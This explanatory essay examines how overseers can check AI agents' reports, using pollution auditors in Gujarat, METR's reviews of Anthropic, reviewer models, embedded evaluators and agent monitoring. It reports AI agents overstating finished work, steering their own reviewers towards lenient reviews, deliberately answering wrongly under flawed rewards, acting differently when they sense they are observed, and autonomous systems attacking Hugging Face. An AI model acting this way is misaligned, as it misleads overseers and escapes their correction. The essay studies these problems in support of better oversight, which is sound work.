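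An overseer could use such an agent to decide which jobs to keep for people. It would help her less in judging whether a particular job had gone well, which was what worried the manager in the migration example.

Training a model to report its confidence can also make its answers worse. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that a badly designed reward can lead a model to answer wrongly on purpose so that its low confidence is justified. The engineer who predicted failure and then caused it had the same incentive. They also show how to design rewards that guard against this behavior.

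### A test that could settle the argument

Neither side on LessWrong based its numbers on work that is hard to check. A good test would use faults that the researchers and the model both know about but the grader usually can't see.

Suppose agents write legal memos, each based on 200 documents. The grader reads only the memo, while the researchers keep a log of every document the agent opened. An agent that skipped half the documents has the information it needs to confess, but the grader could rarely prove the omission from the memo alone. The researchers could let the grader check the log in 50%, 5%, or 0.1% of training cases to control how often false confessions go undetected.

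Researchers should start with a model that sometimes lies in its confessions and train copies of it with and without the confession reward. For each copy, they should measure how many of its incomplete reviews it admits to cutting short and how many complete ones it wrongly says it cut short. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in admissions from 50% to 60%, they would need about 400 incomplete reviews from each copy.

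If Barak and colleagues are right, the trained copies should keep admitting that they skipped documents even when the grader almost never sees the log. The commenter's view implies that they should admit it less often as the grader checks the log less often. The researchers should also test the trained copies on work that can't be checked against a log, such as research plans that a panel of specialists has spent weeks reviewing, without letting the model know about the review.

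## Do auditors, staff surveys and reviewer models make up for missing expertise?

An overseer who doubts an agent's report on its work can ask an outsider to check it. Companies have outsiders audit their accounts, rate their credit and inspect the safety of the food they sell, and they usually choose and pay these checkers themselves. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, measured how much this arrangement distorts the checkers' reports and tested the effect of changing it.

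### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor had to visit three times, measure the factory's air and water pollution, and send the results to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for an inaccurate report.

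According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a factory could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcing the law, and its review of them was mostly a formality.

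Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that qualified for the audits. A random 233 of these got new terms, which differed from the old ones in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Factories on the old terms paid about 24,000 on average.
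- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the factories still audited on the old terms, where the auditors did not expect a check. For one air pollutant, a measure of soot and dust, the auditors had reported 93% of factories within the legal limit, including 73% just below it. The colleges found 59% over the limit and only 19% just below it. The auditors had also reported readings just below the limit for some very clean factories, perhaps because making up a safe number cost less than measuring.

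Under the old terms, the colleges found that 56% of readings across all pollutants were within the limit, while the auditors reported about 85%. If the auditors never invented a violation, about 29 of every 100 readings were false passes. A regulator who saw a reported pass could then be only 56 ÷ 85, or 66%, sure that the reading was within the limit. The auditors would have passed about two-thirds of the readings that should have failed, slightly more than the 60% of failed migrations that the imaginary engineers reported as successes.

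The new terms cut false passes by about 80%, from 29 to 5 in every 100 readings. If the share of readings truly within the limit stayed the same, the chance that a reported pass was real would rise from 66% to 91%.

The auditors already knew how to measure pollution and had not become more skilled. Nine audit firms worked under both sets of terms in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of terms and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass under the new ones.

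Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, in a survey about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty factories on the old terms. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think they were genuine.

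The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one achieved. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped. But the changes probably depended on one another. Auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if factories could choose them, and they could still accept bribes if nobody checked their work.

A regulator who knows nothing about chemistry could assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund, but she could not re-check their readings herself. Without the re-checks, no one could have told accurate auditors from inaccurate ones. Gujarat had engineering colleges that could do the re-checks, and instruments that gave much the same reading regardless of who used them. The judgments that AI companies ask auditors to make are harder to repeat.

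### What sixteen employees thought of Claude

In a February 2026 report on the risks of its AI models, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Its models now scored too high on most of its tests of how well they could work on their own for those tests to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

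In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument and some unpublished evidence behind it. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

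Employees who thought the chance was one in a thousand would have picked the same answer as employees who thought it was 45%, so the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low even if everyone had chosen the lowest option. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote in its risk report that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

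But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that an accurate summary would be that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR removed this criticism from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

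METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. But following up only with employees whose answers implied more risk can distort the result even without pressure. If some staff misread the question and overstated the model's capabilities while others understated them, Anthropic would have corrected only the overstatements.

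The wording also hinted to staff which answer the company expected. The company opened the survey by describing it as a main input for ruling a higher risk level "out or in", and put the key question in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The manager in the migration example would do much the same if she asked her staff to list any faults they didn't expect to find.

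Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any credible report, after months of use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to support the conclusion, and would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the original report.

METR found faults in the survey, most of which anyone who had designed a questionnaire could have spotted if Anthropic had let them see it. It also contributed its own evidence, which required expertise in testing AI models. Anthropic had assumed that models would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, such as biological weapons or hacking. METR thought this was probably right but lacked the expertise in those fields to investigate it deeply.

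Anthropic's agreement with METR also allowed it to veto publication of the review or ask for redactions of sensitive information. The review had no redactions. METR said it hoped to limit such rights to redactions in future.

A veto makes a favourable published review less convincing, because a reader can't know how many unfavourable ones stayed private. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly made up for this by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was carrying out a review. A reader who knew about the review could then have noticed if it never appeared. Similarly, Milgrom's buyer can draw conclusions from a salesman's silence because she knows he has something to show her.

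### Programmers who thought AI had sped them up

METR had another reason to distrust the survey, because programmers in its own earlier study had misjudged how AI affected their speed. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task, with equal probability. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by about 20%, but they had taken 19% longer when they could use AI.

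This result is now out of date as a measurement of AI tools. METR ran a follow-up with newer tools, and in February 2026 it estimated that programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time to finish tasks with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero. METR thought the tools were probably helping more than it had estimated, because many programmers had left out of the study tasks they did not want to do without AI.

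The trial remains useful evidence about self-reports. The programmers had just done the work, on code they knew well, and still could not tell whether the tools had made them faster or slower. Anthropic's staff faced a harder question, since they had to imagine what a new model might do with better tools in three months. METR was especially sceptical of such guesses from people who had not spent much time using the model.

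However, the programmers in the trial overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's employees made the same mistake, they overestimated Opus 4.6's capabilities, and the survey would have exaggerated the risk. The trial is a reason to give the survey little weight in either direction, not to think the model was more dangerous than the staff believed.

### Models that check other models

Surveys and outside experts are slow, so developers often ask another AI model, or a fresh copy of the same one, to check an agent's work. A reviewer model costs little, is always available, and has no financial stake in the launch date.

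Greenblatt, who found that models often oversold their work, also used separate copies of Claude as reviewers. He wrote for Redwood Research that in fairly simple cases they gave a reasonable picture of the work if he asked for a critical review and told them not to trust existing descriptions of it. They had several weaknesses on harder projects.

A polished write-up could convince a reviewer that an agent had achieved something it had not. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating that had taken place. Reviewers without such a warning missed much more. When a reviewer did notice that part of the job was missing, the agent would often call the gap future work or a limitation it had already documented, and the reviewer would often accept the excuse. An agent was much more likely to do the missing work if a human user merely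 hinted that it should.

Agents that could start their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. The same problem arises when an engineer chooses the colleague who will check his tests, or a Gujarat factory chooses its auditor, and in each case someone else can choose the reviewer instead. For an agent, the overseer can start the reviewer herself, give it her original request and the finished files, and withhold the agent's description of what it did.

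Greenblatt also found that a reviewer's ratings could be a surprisingly weak guide to how much an agent had achieved, partly because the runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. This matters when an overseer has an agent attempt a job several times and keeps the version with the highest rating, because extra attempts can make her more likely to keep one that cheated. Suppose one attempt in ten involves cheating, and the reviewer always rates those attempts above honest ones. With a single attempt, the chance that she keeps one that cheated is 10%. With ten attempts, the chance that at least one involves cheating, and so gets the highest rating, is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

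Reviewer models may also have the same blind spots as the models they check. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models for their 2025 paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had each picked at random from three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger, more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them.

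*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, which Shashwat Goel and colleagues published the same year, also found that models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. Models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a reviewer model from a rival company will make independent mistakes.

A model's preference for its own answers is a separate problem, and is sometimes justified. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, another 2025 paper, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used questions with known answers to find out when the preference is justified. Strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. When they were wrong, though, strong models were more biased towards their own answers than weak models were. Reasoning at length before judging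 reduced the bias.

Using a reviewer model from a different company prevents a model from favouring its own work, but it does not help if both models rate the same bad repair as correct. Favouritism may also be the smaller of these two problems, since it could not explain most of the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured.

Fresh reviewers have helped in some cases. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (Nat McAleese and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. It trained on programs in which people had deliberately inserted bugs, so the researchers knew what a good review should find. The model then caught more bugs than people whom OpenAI paid to review code. It also reported bugs that did not exist, but a person working with the model reported fewer of these and still caught about as many real bugs as the model alone. In the experiments by Kumar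 and colleagues, a model that often claimed success on impossible tasks recognised most of them as impossible when it only had to judge whether they were feasible.

In both cases the reviewer had a narrow question to answer. A reviewer can also point to a bug and another person can confirm it, as Christiano argued in his debate with Wentworth. Reviewers seem much less reliable at judging whether a long project has made real progress, which is often what a non-expert most wants to know. She can measure how reliable they are on her own kind of work by hiding a few known faults in it, but she may need an expert to create faults as subtle as the real ones.

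Even expert investigators can end up depending on reviewer models. In July 2026, autonomous AI systems that OpenAI was running attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and Greenblatt investigated, with six days on site at OpenAI. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that they had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later said that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. Readers of the investigators' report were therefore depending on people who had relied on AI agents to describe what OpenAI's systems had done.

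### The auditors due by 31 December

By the end of 2026, outside auditors had become a central part of American plans for overseeing AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had signed a White House accord in September. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor the safety of their models, both by the 31st. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by then to review the company's compliance, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

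These commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Nor is there any agreed standard for what an AI audit should involve, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

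Outside testers have usually worked under tight limits. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate a model called Astra before its release, but it received four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators follow suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives this example and quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that the companies "have all the bargaining power" because no law requires them to let anyone in. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it.

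Some evaluators have also needed approval from the company they were evaluating before they could publish. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post about its June tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testing a finished model just before release can also miss the most important problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and that no test of a final model could have caught it. A model may also do harm inside the company long before release. Apollo, which evaluates models for signs of deception, therefore wanted evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

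In September Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would allow something like this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside groups that will examine its models and safeguards. Each group works on different terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Group | What it will examine | An important limit |
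|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
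| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The evaluators acknowledge that they have less access than an employee. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six-week arrangement is not comparable to employee access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who are not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal messages.

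Evaluators should be able to talk to employees because employees know which questions to ask. "They tell you what you're missing," Von Arx said. The TSB board needed that kind of help, since it did not think to ask about the second data centre. A list of approved employees is likely to leave out some of the people an evaluator would most want to meet. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, and that it expects to deepen them over time.

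OpenAI may also ask for parts of the evaluators' reports to stay secret. But Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see, what OpenAI allowed or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits on its work as essential to the agreement.

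These rights are more valuable than they may look, because readers can use them to see when evidence is missing. But readers can't assume the worst about every gap. A company has good reasons to hide some details, such as ones that would help a hacker, and readers can't easily distinguish those omissions from ones made out of embarrassment. Dye found the same problem with company managers who might not have a forecast to publish.

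### Who pays, and who knows whom

The Gujarat auditors became more honest when the factories stopped choosing and paying them. AI companies still choose their evaluators, but payment arrangements vary. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for the computing. METR says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies or their employees, but it gets free use of their models. It has acknowledged that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

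Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for the first arrangement of this kind and is giving Accenture's evaluators employee-like access. Accenture also has a separate business deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR reports that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

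A government could pay evaluators from a central fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat, but personal ties would be harder to remove. METR shares a building with some employees of AI companies, and has disclosed that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. The field consists of a few dozen organisations, and Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they are assessing.

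Working inside a company could strengthen these ties. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Yet Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people above all. An auditor who avoids staff to stay independent may not learn where to look.

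The Gujarat experiment suggests one way to reduce this problem. Its auditors had many reasons to favour the factories, and some still worked for other factories on the old terms. But they reported more honestly when someone other than the factories chose them, paid them and checked a fifth of their readings. If a second group of evaluators repeated a random fifth of the evaluations done inside an AI company, friendships there would have less influence on the results. But the second group would also need access, and its members would have to come from the same few dozen organisations.

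### Why access is not enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure that letting evaluators see everything at a company produces useful results. Chiodo argues that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving her none, because she can't get anything done. The Hugging Face investigators had six days to deal with a similar problem.

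An auditor with enough time must still work out whether what she sees is typical. The factories in Gujarat knew in advance when their auditors would visit, so they could have run their filters properly on those days. AI models can do something similar without the company telling them to. In August 2026 Transluce reported that leading models behaved differently depending on who they thought the user was. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

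The colleges in Gujarat solved this problem by arriving unannounced. Chiodo wants auditors to do the same with AI by collecting examples of how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt is less enthusiastic about having people read random conversations, because that would not reveal new kinds of problem before they happen.

The most direct way to test how much an auditor's access helps is to give her a model with a problem that the testers already know about. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what it was. Three of the teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read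 its replies, and did not find it.

Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed. But the exercise compared AI auditors' reports with a known answer, as the engineering colleges did with pollution auditors' reports. A government with no expertise of its own could ask for the same test of any auditor a company hires, if it could find someone independent to build the model.

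## Are AI developers in the same position as other overseers?

AI developers are overseers too, and they now get much of their information about their own operations from their models. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced most of the ratings behind this estimate.

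### How Anthropic measured Claude's share

Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes figures that outsiders could use to follow AI progress. The scale comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use. Anthropic placed 26% of its work at AL4, more than 90% at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

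The ratings drew on internal work records, including Slack messages. Many such records are reports that people write to tell colleagues what they have done. The public therefore receives Anthropic's summary of a model's reading of other people's accounts. That information has passed through about as many steps as the information that reached TSB's board.

Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for these measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A rater that gave AI too much credit would inflate the index. The February figure puts some limit on this error. If AI was already collaborating on most tasks in February, a rater that mistook one in ten of those tasks for Claude-led work would have produced a figure well over 1%, even if Claude led none of them. This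 limit applies to the August figure only if the rater used the same standard in both months and the August records did not overstate Claude's role more than the earlier ones did.

People could check the ratings by scoring a random sample of tasks without seeing the model's scores. With 400 tasks, they could estimate a share of 26% to within about 4 points. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor figures like these. Even an accurate index would not show how good the work was, since Claude could lead a task and do it badly.

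METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at results instead. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, its models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In informal polls, however, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little effort into their answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

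The two figures have different starting points, but they would not conflict even if they had the same one. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of code had become the slow step at Anthropic by June. Employees can therefore be right about their own tasks but poor judges of the company's pace. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that AI was speeding up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

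METR and Anthropic read some of the evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

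### How much of the work people read

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. It blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system examined the agents' work afterward. According to Mint, this system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached human reviewers.

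Business Today reports that one or two in every thousand transcripts were flagged, so the agents must have produced 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People saw between one in a million and one in two million of these through this channel. Staff also see some of the agents' work while doing their jobs, but they have little time to read it all. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that agents in Anthropic's research organisations worked 19 hours for every hour that people worked.

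People could estimate how common an ordinary fault is to within about 3 percentage points by reading a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, whether there were a hundred thousand in total or a hundred million. But automated systems pick the 50 transcripts that reach people because they look the most serious, so people cannot tell from them how much those systems miss.

Random samples rarely catch rare events, however. If one transcript in 100,000 involved sabotage, there would be at least 500 cases a week, and a sample of 1,000 transcripts would have a 1% chance of including one. A developer that wants to find these cases has to rely on models to select which transcripts people read.

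### Work that nobody has to vouch for

Some work doesn't require this trust. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A reader who trusts the checker and can confirm that the formal statement means what it should doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Ordinary software tests provide weaker evidence of the same kind.

*My picture of the present in AI* reports that when success is easy to check, AI agents can often complete tasks that would take the best human experts many months. The agents make large errors along the way and sometimes badly misunderstand the situation. The check makes up for this because an agent that mistakenly treats a task as finished fails the test and has to continue.

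A developer can also measure some progress without asking anyone's opinion. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers compare how well their models predict text kept out of training. On its main test, the error measure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. An outsider still has to trust that OpenAI kept the text out of training. The score also cannot show whether a model reports its work honestly.

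Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most tests of AI use self-contained tasks with clear answers, whereas people in real workplaces may disagree about whether someone did a job well even after it is finished. Developers therefore have the best evidence about how AI performs on tasks with clear answers, where they least need to rely on reports.

### What a developer can do that a manager cannot

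The manager in the migration example gets one migration and one report, whereas a developer can start a hundred copies of an agent from the same point and compare the results. If the developer can score those results, it learns how often the agent succeeds and how often failed agents claim success, the two figures the manager most needed. Otherwise, it learns only how consistent the agent is, and the copies could all be making the same mistake.

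Copies of an AI also start without memories. Prendergast's worker could echo his manager's opinion because he had picked it up at work, but a developer can put the same question to a fresh copy that has never seen anyone's opinion of the project. The copy may still have learned in training what raters tend to like.

Developers can also question copies of a model separately, but this advantage is smaller than it seems. Detectives interview suspects separately because two people who invent a story will probably invent different ones. Two copies of a model are more likely to invent the same answer, because the same training shaped both. Disagreement between copies is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between two people. A developer could measure how much weaker by asking copies for the results of tests that never took place and counting how often their invented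 results match.

Developers have a larger advantage in planting tasks with known answers. Employers do this too, but few could give one engineer 300 secret tests. If an agent fails 300 planted tasks and never claims success, the developer can be 95% confident that it would falsely claim success after fewer than about 1% of similar failures.

This applies to real work only if the agent behaves the same way there as in the tests. Suppose it recognises 80% of planted tasks and always admits failure on those, but claims success after 30% of its other failures. In the tests, it would claim success after only 6% of its failures. With the other numbers from the migration example, the developer would think a report of success was 94% likely to be true, but in real work it would be only 77% likely.

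Developers can make planted tasks harder to recognise by reusing real jobs whose outcomes they have since learned. For research tasks, they can give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public and ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer. The authors know the subject unusually well, but their grade is still an opinion, and they may prefer answers that resemble their own.

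### Reading the agent and changing it

AI developers can record a model's internal activity and train a second model to describe it in words, whereas employers cannot observe an engineer's thoughts. This gives developers information that the first model did not choose to report. The second model can have its own blind spots, though, especially if the developer builds it from the model it is meant to examine.

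MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment on seven variants of a small model, some with a quirk about Italian food and others with one about submarines. The researchers built three tools to detect the quirks from changes in internal activity, using an Italian-food model for one, a submarine model for another and a model with neither quirk for the third. They gave all seven variants ordinary prompts that mentioned neither subject and compared how well the tools detected the quirks.

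| Tool built from | Detecting the Italian-food quirk | Detecting the submarine quirk |
|---|---|---|
| Italian-food model | 0.19 | about 0.7 |
| Submarine model | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Model with neither quirk | 0.65 | about 0.7 |

Each tool largely missed the quirk it shared with the model it was examining. A developer can avoid this problem by building the tool from a different model, but the developer has to suspect which flaws the two models might share. Even a perfect reading of a model's beliefs would not help when those beliefs are wrong. If an agent sincerely but wrongly thinks the backups would survive a fire, its internal activity should show that belief.

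An employer can offer an engineer a bonus, but a developer can also change an agent's habits through training, and every new copy then has the improvement. Confession training is one attempt to do this. But training can also make an agent worse, and Greenblatt thinks it has done so by rewarding work that only looks finished.

How a developer uses its tests also matters. Suppose half of the models it trains are misleading, and a test catches 80% of those without failing any honest ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains another, the first to pass has a 17% chance of being misleading. If the developer instead keeps training the same model until it passes, it may teach the model to pass while still being misleading, and it no longer knows how likely a passing model is to be misleading.

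### One flaw in thirty thousand agents

Copies share faults as well as improvements. Suppose there are 100 projects, each with a 5% chance of containing a fault that nobody checks for. If 100 engineers make their mistakes independently, about five projects will have the fault. If copies of one model do all the work and share every blind spot, there is a 95% chance that no project has the fault and a 5% chance that all of them do.

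The average number of faults is the same, but the developer is worse off if it could survive five failures but not a hundred. Different engineers also notice different things, so one of them might warn the others. In practice, copies of a model don't behave identically, because their instructions and materials vary, but replacing many people with one model still removes some of this protection.

Like AI developers, employers select for appearances when they promote whoever looks successful. But an engineer usually arrives with habits the employer did not create. Training can shape an AI agent over a huge number of attempts, so a small flaw in the scoring has many more chances to affect its behaviour. As a result, a developer's mistakes do more harm than an employer's, and its successes are more useful.

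### When nobody will see the outcome

None of these tools lets a developer determine whether an answer is right if nobody ever learns the correct one. Running the agent more times produces more answers, and running separate copies shows whether the answers are consistent. Planted tasks need known answers, so they test the agent on questions other than the ones nobody can check. Internal activity shows at most what the agent believes, and training requires a source of scores.

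*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies this to AI safety. Developers can't safely test whether a powerful system is aligned by giving it the chance to cause a disaster and seeing whether it does. They have to measure something else, such as honesty in ordinary tests, and judge how well it predicts the behaviour they care about. The paper calls this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Another example is deciding which lines of research deserve more resources.

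The manager has a similar problem with her backups, but she can order a rehearsal. A developer can rehearse some dangers in a simulation, but can't use one to test how a model will behave once it detects that the situation is real.

### What principal-agent theory covers

Economists have studied delegation for half a century, so one might expect their theory to show how badly delegating to AI could go. One measure of the cost is the agency rent, which is whatever an agent gets beyond the least he would accept for the job. If an engineer would do a migration for £50,000 but charges £60,000 because the manager can't tell how long it should take, his rent is £10,000.

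The economist Robin Hanson argued that people who expect AI to be radically different from the cases in this large literature should have to explain why. In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson surveyed the literature and consulted several economists to see whether it contradicted the main stories about AI risk. They concluded that the literature mostly did not address those stories.

One reason is that the models rarely include an agent who is cleverer than the principal. An extensive search found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if she cannot see which one he chose. Many stories about AI accidents assume instead that the system does something nobody had thought of, and models that rule this out cannot be used as evidence that it is unlikely.

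Carlier and Davidson also found that small changes in the assumptions can transform the best contract, so they saw no general answer to how large AI's rents would be. They were more hopeful about new models for particular questions. For example, harder tasks and weaker monitoring should raise rents, while competition between agents that are easy to copy should lower them.

Hanson replied that human agency relationships involve many things the principal doesn't know about, and that economists could model this ignorance. The TSB case supports him, since TSB's board did not know that testing only one data centre was a possibility. Carlier and Davidson answered that the results of such a model mostly reflect its author's assumptions. An economist can assume that a board has overlooked something, but the board can't learn from the model what it overlooked.

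Economists also usually assume that courts will enforce a contract, and some critics doubt that courts could enforce one against a very powerful AI system. A commenter on the survey thought this objection missed the point because a developer sets a model's goals directly, which makes the "contract" part of the agent. That would give developers a great advantage over employers if training reliably produced the intended goals, but the agents' overclaiming suggests that it does not yet.

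### Delegating without knowing the agent's skill or aims

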